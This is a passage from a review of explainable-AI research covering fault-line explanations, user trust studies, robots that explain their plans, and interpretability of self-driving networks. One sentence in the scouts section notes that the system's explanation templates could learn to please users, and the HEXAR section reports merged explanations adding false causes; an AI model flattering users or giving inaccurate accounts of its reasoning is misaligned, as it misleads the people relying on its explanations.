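X-ToM explains a recogniser that already produces parse graphs. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) instead explains an ordinary image network, using fault-lines. A fault-line is the smallest set of concepts that would have to be added to or removed from an image to change the network's label to a particular alternative. If the network labels a picture "goat" and a user asks why it didn't choose "sheep", the fault-line might be to add wool and remove the beard and horns.

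Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, describe how to find one:

1. Measure how strongly each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer affects each class score, and keep the image regions that correspond to the most influential maps.
2. Group the regions that produce similar activations. Each group becomes a concept.
3. Use TCAV to find the concepts that matter most for each class.
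4. Search for the smallest set of changes that switches the label.

Nobody has to choose or label the concepts beforehand, but someone still has to name them afterwards, for example by looking at a group of woolly patches and calling it "wool".

For the goat, the search in the last step minimises

α × D + β × (concepts removed) + λ × (concepts added)

where D = max(goat score − sheep score, −τ), calculated after the changes. D falls as the goat's lead shrinks, and stops falling once the sheep leads by τ. The other two terms penalise every change, so the search has no reason to continue after that.

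Suppose the goat score is 4 points ahead, τ and α are 1, and each change has a penalty of 0.5. Adding wool reduces the lead by 2.5 points, removing the horns by 1.5, removing the beard by 1, and removing an upturned tail by 0.8.

| Changes | Goat's lead | D | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Add wool | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add wool, remove horns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
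| Add wool, remove horns and beard | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Add wool, remove horns, beard and tail | −1.8 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The search stops at the combination of wool, horns and beard, which has the lowest total. The tail also makes the animal look like a goat, but the explanation leaves it out because changing it isn't necessary.

The result depends on the penalties. If each change cost 3 instead of 0.5, making no changes would still give a total of 4, but the three changes would give 8. The search would then leave the label as "goat" and fail to find a fault-line. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully debugging model mistakes using conceptual counterfactual explanations*, developed a related method for explaining a classifier's errors. In a 2021 preprint of the same title, they point out that CoCoX has no constraint to keep its counterfactuals valid and handles only one image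 at a time. Their method adds such a constraint and can look for the causes of errors across a batch of images.

CX-ToM edits the network's activations rather than generating a realistic picture of a woolly, hornless goat. As with other methods that edit activations, the result may be activations that no photograph would produce. The printed formula for the edit also can't be quite right. It multiplies the activations by one term for the removed concepts and another for the added ones. If the search only removes concepts, as for the toad, the term for additions is zero and so every activation becomes zero, so the program presumably does something different.

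Preparing the concepts for 80 classes took about 37 hours on one graphics card, and finding each fault-line took about 40 seconds. This is fast enough for a developer studying past mistakes, but too slow for a conversation about every picture.

### Choosing the contrast for the user

With 80 classes, a user could contrast the network's label with 79 others. Users who have an alternative in mind can name it, but others may need help finding a useful comparison, so CX-ToM learns which alternatives to suggest.

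Akula and colleagues give the example of a picture that the network labels "woman", where the alternatives are "man" and "deer". The best contrast is "man" for a user who knows that the network is good at recognising people but doubts that it can tell men from women, and "deer" for a user who doubts that it can recognise people at all.

The team trained this part of CX-ToM with 15 people. Each person chose a picture, then chose an alternative from a list the system supplied. After seeing the fault-line, they answered a question about which features were important in the network. The system received a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative reward for a wrong one, and shorter dialogues received higher rewards.

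CX-ToM's model of the user is much simpler than X-ToM's. It tracks which classes have already come up in the dialogue and learns which alternatives tend to help, whereas X-ToM builds a parse graph of what the user has recognised. Akula and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple way to learn users' preferences and not an attempt to reconstruct what is in someone's mind. CX-ToM takes the idea of adapting to the user from X-ToM and its explanations from fault-lines, but it doesn't really merge the two.

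### What people learned from fault-lines

The main study used VGG-16, a widely used image network, with 57 concepts. It had eleven groups, each with 12 people who had no background in computer vision and 5 who had trained image networks themselves. Everyone saw 25 pictures with the network's labels, and every group except one also saw a particular kind of explanation. They then saw eight new pictures without labels or explanations, and predicted how the network would label them. The justified trust scores for seven of the groups were:

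| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| CVE, which swaps in regions from another image | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines without a model of the user | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines with a model of the user (CX-ToM) | 72.1% | 74.5% |

It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The paper defines justified trust as the percentage of the network's successes that a person predicts plus the percentage of its failures that they predict. Someone who tossed a coin for each picture would score about 100 on that definition, but the paper gives 6.6 percent for random guessing. The results make more sense as the percentage of labels that people predicted correctly. Even then, the standard deviation of 1.1 points for non-experts who used CX-ToM is surprisingly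 small, because one more correct answer out of eight would raise a person's score by 12.5 points.

Most of the improvement came from the fault-lines. The model of the user added 3 points for non-experts and 4 points for experts. For non-experts, that is about three more correct answers out of the 96 given by a group of 12 people. In similar studies with two other networks, it added between 1 and 4 points, but those groups had only four non-experts and two experts each. Scores were higher with the model of the user in all six comparisons, so it may well help, but the benefit seems small.

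One weakness of the comparison between fault-lines and other explanations is that the researchers removed poor concepts and fault-lines by hand, because they couldn't find an automatic way to do it. People therefore saw better explanations than the method would produce on its own.

People may also have learned more about the categories than about the network. One fault-line changed "deerhound" to "greyhound" by removing woolliness and adding a black and white pattern. Someone who learns that deerhounds are woolly will get better at recognising deerhounds, and also at predicting the network's labels, because the network usually recognises deerhounds too. They can do this without learning anything about the network's mistakes. The paper reports a single score, so readers can't see how well people predicted the labels that were wrong.

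A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Groups of four people compared an older network, AlexNet, with a more accurate one, ResNet-50, using only pictures that both had labelled correctly. Because the two networks gave the same answers, knowing more about dogs wouldn't have helped. People who saw CX-ToM's explanations identified ResNet-50 as the more reliable network, with an average confidence of 7.7 out of 9. Those who saw TCAV or Grad-CAM explanations also chose correctly, but their average confidence was only 4.9 and 2.6, respectively. The task is closer to what a buyer or regulator would need to do, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

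### The missing level

X-ToM shows how the recogniser identified a person from their parts, and CX-ToM adds what would have changed a label. Neither system offers a decision rationale, because a classifier that always picks the class with the highest score has no goals and doesn't take the consequences of a mistake into account.

X-ToM's "utility function" rates explanations, not the recogniser's decisions. It estimates how useful a given patch would be to the user at that point in the dialogue. That would fit Gunning and Aha's description of the third level as "priority and loss for explanations". A decision rationale would require the recogniser to be part of a system that acts, where mistaking a woman for a deer has different consequences from mistaking her for a man.

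### Later work on contrasts and users

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, continue the work on contrasts between classes. They divide the difference between two class scores among the concepts, rather than searching for a set of concepts that would change the label. To do this, they raise all the concepts from zero to their actual strength and add up how much each one changes the difference during the increase. A positive total for a concept favours the network's label, and a negative one favours the alternative.

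If a concept raised the score for "beagle" by 3 and the score for "English foxhound" by 2.5, it would contribute only 0.5 to the choice between them. An ordinary importance score would make the concept look like strong evidence for a beagle, although most of that evidence supports both breeds. Visser and colleagues found that such shared evidence was common for beagles and foxhounds, which the network often confuses. One of the concepts they extracted from beagle pictures even favoured "foxhound". More concepts distinguished beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

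They checked the method on 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts at a time from the activations. Removing the concepts that the method ranked highest changed the difference between the scores more than removing random ones. The ranking also did better than ordinary importance scores, especially for concepts that favoured the alternative. Because the method loses some information when it translates activations into concepts, the researchers trust the order and direction of the results more than their exact size. The method works for any pair of classes it is given, so it doesn't determine which contrast a particular user needs.

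*CoAX* (2026) offers a richer model of the user. It simulates how people interpret scores that show the importance of each input feature, drawing on theories of how people learn from examples and how limited their attention and memory are. The simulation predicts users' decisions well. CoAX models how a user reasons from an explanation, while X-ToM estimates what the user has recognised. A system that did both might predict when someone is likely to misread a correct explanation.

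*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) bases its explanations on how people already think about spotting fake reviews. It measured only how people perceived the explanations, and it calls for tests of whether people make better decisions with them and trust the system appropriately over time. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, identify a related gap. Studies of robots that model their users rarely check whether the explanations match the robot's actual reasoning. X-ToM's second stage partly checks this, because people with a mistaken idea of how a system works will often mispredict its behaviour on new pictures.

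## Combining levels in robot planning

A robot's actions have consequences, so its user may want reasons that an image classifier can't have. The UCLA team studied such explanations in two systems. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that opens medicine bottles and displays both its plan and what it senses by touch. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game with simulated robot scouts. The scouts also explain how they weigh one goal against another, which is closer to a decision rationale.

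### Learning to open a bottle

A robot can't easily learn from video how to open a safety cap, because the crucial step may be a push or squeeze that a camera doesn't show. Edmonds and colleagues therefore recorded people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. They collected 64 demonstrations: 29 with an ordinary cap, 23 with a push-and-twist cap, and 12 with a cap that people pinch at certain points.

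From the labelled sequences of actions, a program learned a task grammar. This is an And-Or graph whose smallest units are actions, such as "grasp", "push" and "twist", instead of patches of an image. The program looked for the grammar with the highest value of

P(grammar | demonstrations) ∝ e^(−c × size of grammar) × P(demonstrations | grammar)

where c is a constant. A grammar that listed all 64 sequences separately would fit them well, but the first factor would penalise its size. A tiny grammar that allowed any action at any time would make each demonstration very unlikely.

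The grammar also gives the probability of each possible next action:

P(next action | actions so far) = P(actions so far, then next action) / P(actions so far)

If 30 percent of the grammar's sequences begin with "grasp, push" and 24 percent begin with "grasp, push, twist", the probability of a twist after "grasp, push" is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. A planner that uses only the grammar picks actions at random according to these probabilities, because always choosing the most likely action would make the planner too rigid.

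The grammar knows nothing about the forces on the cap. For that, the team trained a touch-based predictor with three parts:

1. An autoencoder compresses 80 measurements of a person's hand position and forces into eight numbers.
2. A second network converts the robot's four measurements, one for the gripper's position and three for force, into the same eight-number form.
3. A third network takes those eight numbers and the current action, and predicts what a person would do next.

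The second network is necessary because a gripper and a five-fingered hand produce different tactile data. The network learned from cases in which the robot and a person both succeeded at the same action.

### Joining the grammar to touch

A parser combines the grammar with the touch predictor. Parsers usually work out how a sentence fits the rules of a language. This one extends a standard algorithm, the Earley parser, and treats actions as words. It looks for the action sequence with the highest joint probability given the grammar and the touch predictor, considering only sequences that the grammar allows.

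In a worked example, the grammar alone makes a push more likely than a pinch after a grasp, by 0.6 to 0.4. When the parser also uses the sensor readings, the pinch becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.119 for sequences that begin with "grasp, pinch" and 0.060 for those that begin with "grasp, push". After the robot acts, the parser treats that action as certain and discards every sequence that doesn't have it at that step.

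Edmonds and colleagues tested the robot on the three bottles from the demonstrations and two new ones, with 31 attempts per bottle. The joint system had the highest success rate on every bottle. Overall, it was significantly better than the grammar alone (P = 0.0015) and the touch predictor alone (P < 0.001), which did about equally well (P = 0.72).

The grammar did slightly better than the touch predictor on the ordinary cap and worked well on new bottles. The touch predictor did better on the pinch cap, but much worse on new bottles, which felt different. Combining them helped more as the locks became more complicated. The joint system can put known actions in a new order but can't invent new actions, and the researchers designed each of the robot's movements by hand.

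### Five groups watch the same robot

The system can display both parts while the robot works. A symbolic display shows the sequence of actions the planner is following. A touch display shows the gripper's palm, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force.

The symbolic display resembles a concept composition, with actions in place of body parts. The touch display shows some of the evidence for the next action. Neither shows what would have happened if the robot had pinched instead of pushed, or what it would lose by failing. The system therefore combines two sources of information about a plan but does not cover all three levels of explanation.

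Edmonds and colleagues divided 150 students into five groups to find out what people gained from the displays. Everyone watched the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos, and three groups also saw the symbolic display, the touch display or both. The fifth group read a short text written by the researchers after each video, such as a statement that the key actions were pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

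Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation. After each step, they chose the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5 percent. The average results were:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
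| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text after the video | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the symbolic display and the combined display raised both prediction and trust. The text summary raised prediction but not trust, and the touch display had no significant effect on either. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that live displays of a robot's decisions build trust better than text summaries do.

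### How strong the results are

The text differed from the live displays in form, but it also came after the video instead of during it and gave less detail. Any of these differences could explain the lower trust ratings. To separate them, researchers could show the same sentences live, or show the symbolic display only at the end. The evidence against the text concerns only trust, since it wasn't significantly worse than either symbolic display for prediction.

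A second difficulty is the number of comparisons. Five groups make ten pairs, and if all ten tests were independent and no explanation had any effect, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one result below 0.05. The usual strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005. The methods section specifies two-tailed t-tests with a threshold of 0.05 and mentions no correction. These were the significant differences:

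| Comparison | P for trust | P for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both displays and no explanation | 0.019 | **0.002** |
| Symbolic display and no explanation | 0.027 | **0.004** |
| Text and no explanation | Not significant | 0.036 |
| Both displays and text | 0.022 | Not significant |
| Symbolic display and text | 0.030 | Not significant |

Only the two results in bold pass the strict threshold, and neither is about trust. Counting only the four comparisons against no explanation would loosen the threshold to 0.0125, but the trust results would still miss it. The correction is cautious, though, and a test of all five groups together found some difference in trust (P = 0.026). The type of explanation may well affect trust, but this study doesn't firmly establish which displays raise it.

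The evidence on prediction is better, though the test was fairly narrow. Its eight options used action names that the symbolic display had already taught, so familiarity with the vocabulary could account for part of the benefit, as it could for X-ToM. The new video also showed only a success, so the test didn't measure whether people could foresee failures, which justified trust also requires. The trust rating doesn't measure this either. All the groups had seen the same success and the same failure, so a higher rating might mean that the display made people more optimistic without making them more accurate.

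Edmonds and colleagues also conclude more broadly that the parts of a system that explain it best need not be the parts that make it perform best. Touch was vital for the pinch cap, but the touch display did little for trust. The idea is plausible, since a signal can be useful to a system but hard for people to read. But the study supports it only indirectly. The symbolic group differed significantly from the group with no explanation and the touch group did not, but the symbolic and touch groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure.

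If the conclusion is right, designers may be tempted to show only the part of an explanation that people like. For a pinch cap, they might hide the touch readings that led the robot to pinch. In this experiment, hiding them was unnecessary because people who saw both displays did at least as well as those who saw only the symbolic one.

### Scouts that learn the user's priorities

The bottle robot had a fixed goal, but in the game that Yuan and colleagues designed, three scouts don't know at first what their user wants. They must find a safe route across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, with four goals: to arrive quickly, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. The game gives the user a percentage weight for each goal, but the user can't tell the scouts these weights. The user only accepts or rejects the one route that each scout proposes per round.

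The scouts rate a plan by the weighted sum of its expected results for the four goals. They begin with a weight of 0.25 for every goal, and use the user's answers to improve these estimates in two stages. The first assumes that the user is more likely to accept a proposal if it makes the plan better:

P(accept) = e^(βV₁) / (e^(βV₁) + e^(βV₀))

V₁ and V₀ are the values of plans with and without the proposal, and β controls how consistently the user picks the better option. The program then shifts the weights to make the user's actual answer more likely.

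For example, suppose a detour would add 2 points for investigating devices and cost 2 points for time. With equal weights these cancel out, so the predicted chance that the user accepts is 0.5. If the user does accept, β is 1. With a small learning rate of 0.1, the weight on devices then rises to 0.35 and the weight on time falls to 0.15. The predicted chance that the user accepts a similar detour rises to about 0.6.

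The second stage assumes that the user is trying to teach the scouts. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, in which someone who asks for "warm" coffee usually means coffee that isn't hot, because they could have said "hot". With three proposals, the user can give eight combinations of answers. The program compares the combination it received with the others, using

P(answers) ∝ e^(−β₂ × distance²)

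Here β₂ plays a similar role to β, and "distance" is how far the scouts' weights would be from the user's true weights after those answers. The true weights are unknown, so the program uses the result of the first stage in their place and then adjusts the weights again. This gets more information out of each answer, but only if the user is choosing answers to be helpful.

The scouts' choice of proposals also affects what the user learns. Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose the best plan according to their current weights, so that a user who saw all three ignore suspicious devices would realise that the scouts' weight on devices was too low. A program designed only to gather information would instead propose whatever it was most uncertain about.

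### What the explanations changed

The experiment compared three groups of 45 students. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each route, such as its being among the top 1 percent for saving time. The third saw the routes, the brief reason and a fuller one that described trade-offs, for example that a scout prioritized saving time over exploring the map and collecting resources. The fuller reason also showed how the scouts' weights had changed. The learning program was the same for all three groups.

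The fuller version gives a decision rationale in terms of goals and costs, and it describes weights that the scouts actually use to choose routes. However, the program selects its sentence templates partly by how satisfied the user was with earlier explanations, so it could learn to please the user, a risk that Dazeley and colleagues warned about.

Yuan and colleagues measured alignment by comparing the order in which the scouts and the user ranked the four goals. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is

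tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The scouts reached about 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, they put 60, 70 and 75 percent of the pairs in the right order.

The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game (P < 0.001), and the scouts' alignment levelled off at about that point, after roughly four rounds of feedback in a game of about 16. The scouts still hadn't learned the user's priorities completely, since even the best group's average alignment was well below 1. But explanations clearly helped, and because the program was the same in all three groups, the improvement must have come from users giving more informative answers.

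Brief explanations were enough for this purpose, because the scouts learned no better from users who saw the full version. But the full version helped users understand the scouts. From halfway through the game, these users estimated the scouts' current weights more accurately than either other group. Users who saw only proposals never improved significantly at this. Part of the full version's advantage is unsurprising, because it gave users information about the weights they had to estimate. Games with the full version also took longer, averaging 32 minutes, compared with 22.5 minutes for brief explanations and 21 for none.

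The researchers removed some participants in a way that may exaggerate the differences between groups. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 148 participants. They then removed another 13 whose alignment scores were unusually high or low, seven of them from the group with full explanations. Removing people because of their results makes each group look more uniform, which tends to lower P-values. The strongest differences would probably remain if these 13 people were included, but the differences between full and brief explanations might not, because their P-values ranged from 0.019 to 0.031.

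"Value alignment" also has a limited meaning here, because the scouts estimated four numbers that the experimenters had assigned, not what the users cared about. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, possibly because the scouts always reached their destination and gave people little reason to doubt them. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) suggests that outcomes can strongly affect trust. After watching videos of a robot moving objects, participants bet $2 of their payment either on its next success or on a coin toss. Their confidence recovered if the robot eventually succeeded, whatever the type of earlier failure. Unlike a rating from 0 to 100, a bet also shows whether people will act on their trust.

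More recent work uses explanations to help people correct a robot directly. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that earlier methods could explain a robot's mistaken belief but gave the person no way to correct it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm requests demonstrations by simply asking, by showing what it would currently do and then asking, or by naming the feature of the task it is unsure about. A person who knows what the arm is unsure about can demonstrate exactly that, whereas the scouts had to work out the user's priorities from yes-or-no answers.

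### When to explain

A robot that moves among people also has to decide when to speak. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a four-legged guide robot. A language model turned the robot's camera detections, and in some conditions its planned route, into spoken phrases of at most eight words. Twelve people followed the robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

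Each person tried three versions. One mentioned only obstacles, every 3 seconds. Another covered obstacles and the route at the same rate. The third covered both every 2 seconds and drew on more camera frames. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was higher for obstacles and route every 3 seconds (3.74) than every 2 seconds (3.26), and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.038). Trust was also higher at 3 seconds (3.81 versus 3.49), but not significantly so after correction (P = 0.063). Adding the route also seemed to help, though not significantly after correction.

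The best comment rate may depend on the user. Sighted participants found the more frequent comments excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Those two also said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it more. This is worrying because the confident tone didn't indicate which comments were accurate. The robot sometimes announced turns that didn't exist, and its detector missed walls and support beams that some participants bumped into.

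Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people when they would want an explanation from a kitchen-cleaning robot. People wanted one when the robot did something surprising, and they preferred a short explanation that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances that mattered to its decision. The researchers based two algorithms on these preferences, one to identify surprising actions and one to construct the explanation.

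To recognise a surprise, a robot needs some estimate of what the person expects. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a UCLA dissertation, uses parse graphs for this. In a simulated kitchen, a robot preparing a meal with a person keeps one parse graph for its own plan and infers another for the person's. It explains only when the most probable version of the person's plan differs from its own. For example, if a salad needs another lettuce cut and the person goes to fetch a new one instead, the robot describes what each of them should do next. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, finds that And-Or graphs and similar hierarchical models are very common for representing such shared plans.

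The rule avoids needless interruptions, but it can fail if the robot infers the wrong plan. It also isn't obvious that robots should always volunteer information. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compared a robot that described its abilities unprompted with one that did so only in response to the user. It found no significant difference, although speech recognition errors made the second version harder to judge.

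### Which part of the robot should answer

A robot that has decided to explain must also choose what kind of explanation to give. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) separates two aspects of an explanation: how precisely the robot describes what it is doing, and whether it justifies its action. Each aspect can be low or high, which makes four kinds of explanation. A similar design for the bottle study would have shown whether the text failed to raise trust because it was short or because of what it covered.

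*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) covers robots made of several specialised parts. The home-assistance robot in the paper has five: a planner, navigation, speech, a skill for asking people for help, and a pizza recommender. Each part has its own explainer. For example, a language model uses the plan to explain planning errors, a causal model produces counterfactuals about requests for help, and LIME finds which ingredient mattered most to a pizza recommendation.

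Users don't know which part caused a problem, so they ask general questions such as "Why didn't you bring it?" A selector finds the right explainer. If a part failed or the plan was invalid, it uses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

The researchers created 20 situations, each with three versions of the task and three questions, making 180 cases. They compared the selector with two alternatives. In one, all five explainers answered and a language model merged their answers. In the other, a single language model read all the robot's records.

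| Method | Found the real cause | Included a false statement | Fully accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer, chosen by the selector | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model for everything | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |

Merging usually preserved the real cause but added false ones. In one case, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. The selected explainer gave that reason. The merged explanation included it too, but added the false claim that the robot's plan was wrong because it had left out a trip to the kitchen.

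The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases, but the test suited it because Love and colleagues had assigned each situation to a single part of the robot. In many situations, a failed skill or invalid plan identified that part automatically. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and no users took part. Real problems can involve several parts at once, as when a robot fails to notice a person and then plans a route through them. The framework lets the selector call more than one explainer in such a case, but it would then have to merge their answers, and merging produced many false statements in the test.

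## Explaining learned driving systems

HEXAR could choose between explainers because its robot had separate parts for planning, navigation and speech. Engineers traditionally built self-driving cars from separate parts too. Many newer driving systems consist largely of one network, which has fewer obvious places to attach an explanation. Some of these networks generate their own explanations.

### Three designs

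In a modular system, a perception module detects objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. The modules exchange data in formats that engineers designed, such as a list of vehicles with their positions and speeds. An explainer can read this data directly. If the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, an investigator can check whether the mistake began in the perception module or in a later one.

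An end-to-end network turns camera images and the car's recent motion into a trajectory, a planned path with timings. Its developers train the whole network together. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) points out that this removes the interfaces that let engineers test one module at a time. People trying to explain a decision can still edit the images or search the activations, and they can compare ratings if the network rates several trajectories before it picks one.

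A vision-language-action model handles text as well as images, and often writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory. Passengers can read this text, but the network that generates it is as opaque as the other networks.

### Predictions that form too late

A car can cope with most traffic without predicting much, because following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance is usually enough. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested whether three driving networks predict where other vehicles will go. One network learned by imitating human drivers and another by reinforcement learning. The third, SMART, is a more advanced imitation-learning model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three used recorded vehicle positions and maps, not camera images, so the study doesn't cover detection.

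The team divided a 100-metre square around the car into 64 cells. They trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations, which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The raw input alone is often enough to predict this, since a vehicle going straight will probably continue. They therefore trained similar probes on the raw input and measured how much better the probes on the activations performed. For the network that copied humans, this improvement grew until about 10,000 training scenes and then levelled off. It was much smaller for turning vehicles than for those going straight.

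More data helped the first two networks to ignore distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. Both networks also depended on traffic. They left the road more often when all the other vehicles were removed from a simulation, even though this should have made driving easier.

The results for collisions are more worrying. In the network that copied humans, the signal for the danger area near the car stayed weak and diffuse until the last second before a crash. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but there was less evidence because it rarely crashed.

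To find out whether these predictions affect the car's own plan, the team edited them. In an early layer, they changed the activations g for one vehicle to

g′ = g + (α / n) × Σ wₛ

Here wₛ is the probe's direction for the cell where the network should now predict the vehicle to be at time s, n is the number of times, and α sets the strength of the edit. A second probe then read the car's own plan from a later layer. Some edits placed another vehicle's predicted position in the car's path, and others replaced a wrong prediction with the right one.

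The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the network that copied humans, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give. But only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake, and the "plan" was a probe's reading rather than the path the car drove. Jeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the grid is coarse. Each grid cell is 12.5 metres wide, more than three ordinary lanes, so many lane changes would not register.

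### Concepts behind a trajectory's score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied end-to-end networks that use camera images. One of them, GTRS, scores many candidate trajectories, with separate outputs for progress, avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. It then picks the trajectory with the best combined score. The separate scores come close to a decision rationale, because comparing them for two trajectories shows what the car would gain and lose by switching.

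The researchers wanted to know where the ratings came from, so they inserted a sparse autoencoder with 256 latents just before the outputs. They named latents by looking at the scenes and image regions that activated them most. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to each rating:

contribution = (change in rating per unit of the latent) × (latent − its average)

If a latent is 1.5 above its average and each unit raises the rating by 0.2, its estimated contribution is 0.3. For the strongest latents, this estimate was checked by setting the latent to its average and recalculating the rating.

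In one scene, the car followed another vehicle straight ahead at a place where it could also have turned left. A latent for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the trajectory the network chose. An explanation that only listed the active concepts would have presented the markings as a reason for going straight.

Latents for "car ahead" influenced all the ratings, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers think the network had learned that a vehicle close in front often means there is a junction or traffic light nearby. Such a network might rate a trajectory as legal because of the car in front, so telling a passenger that it "obeyed the traffic light" would be misleading. In a second network, iPad, removing the rear camera's image left the latents unchanged, so a vehicle visible only to that camera could hardly be a reason for anything the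 network did.

Finally, they switched off three latents in GTRS that seemed to do harm. These are the scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable ground | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

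The car became safer and slower. Its overall score was also higher than the 0.524 that GTRS achieved without an autoencoder. The three latents may not account for all of that improvement, since a larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 without any edits. The researchers also chose the latents for their effects rather than for what they represented. The experiment therefore shows that latents can affect driving, but it doesn't test whether names such as "car ahead" are right.

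### Taking objects out of the picture

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, avoided the problem of naming latents by editing the images. They tested Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model, on 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore. An image generator removed one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of images. Because the model generates several possible trajectories for each image, the team averaged them and measured the mean distance between the average trajectories before and after the edit.

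Removing a bus moved the trajectory by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 for a green one, although the program could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Other results made less sense. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

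The rankings were also unstable. When the team repeated the test with different random seeds, only 39.7 percent of the objects that ranked in a scene's top three stayed there in all the runs. Across all objects, 5.7 percent kept exactly the same rank. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's actual path in 49.3 percent of cases, which is close to chance. Some of the measured movement may therefore be random variation. Repeated runs on an unedited image would show how much.

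Panda and colleagues suggest instead that the model responds to the scene as a whole. If a person on the crossing and two red lights all indicate that the car should stop, removing any one of them may change little. This is plausible, and removing objects in groups, as Canizales and colleagues did with concepts, would help test it. But the test conditions were also unusual, because the team blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, whereas it normally receives several views over time.

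The evaluation covered trajectories but not the model's written reasons, because the trajectory determines whether the car is safe. The results therefore can't show whether those reasons mention the objects that influenced the trajectory.

### Simulating what other drivers might have done

Deleting a vehicle from an image is a crude way to find out why a car changed lanes, since the reason may be what the other vehicle was doing. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built CEMA to answer such questions by simulation. They used it to explain IGP2, a modular planner that predicts other drivers' goals and tries out manoeuvres before choosing one. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA works as follows:

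1. Return to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the traffic might have developed from there, drawing the other drivers' goals at random from IGP2's predictions.
3. Record whether the car changes lanes in each simulation, what the other vehicles do, and how the car fares on time, collisions, comfort and reaching its goal.
4. Compare the simulations in which it changes lanes with the others.

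The comparison produces two kinds of explanation. One concerns the car's purposes and is a decision rationale. For each kind of reward, CEMA calculates

effect = average with the lane change − average without it

Suppose the car changes lanes in 60 of 100 simulations and takes 20 seconds on average to reach its goal in those, compared with 26 seconds in the other 40. If nothing else differs as much, CEMA will report that the car changed lanes to save time. For the other kind of explanation, CEMA fits a simple classifier that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour, and reports the features with the largest weights as the causes.

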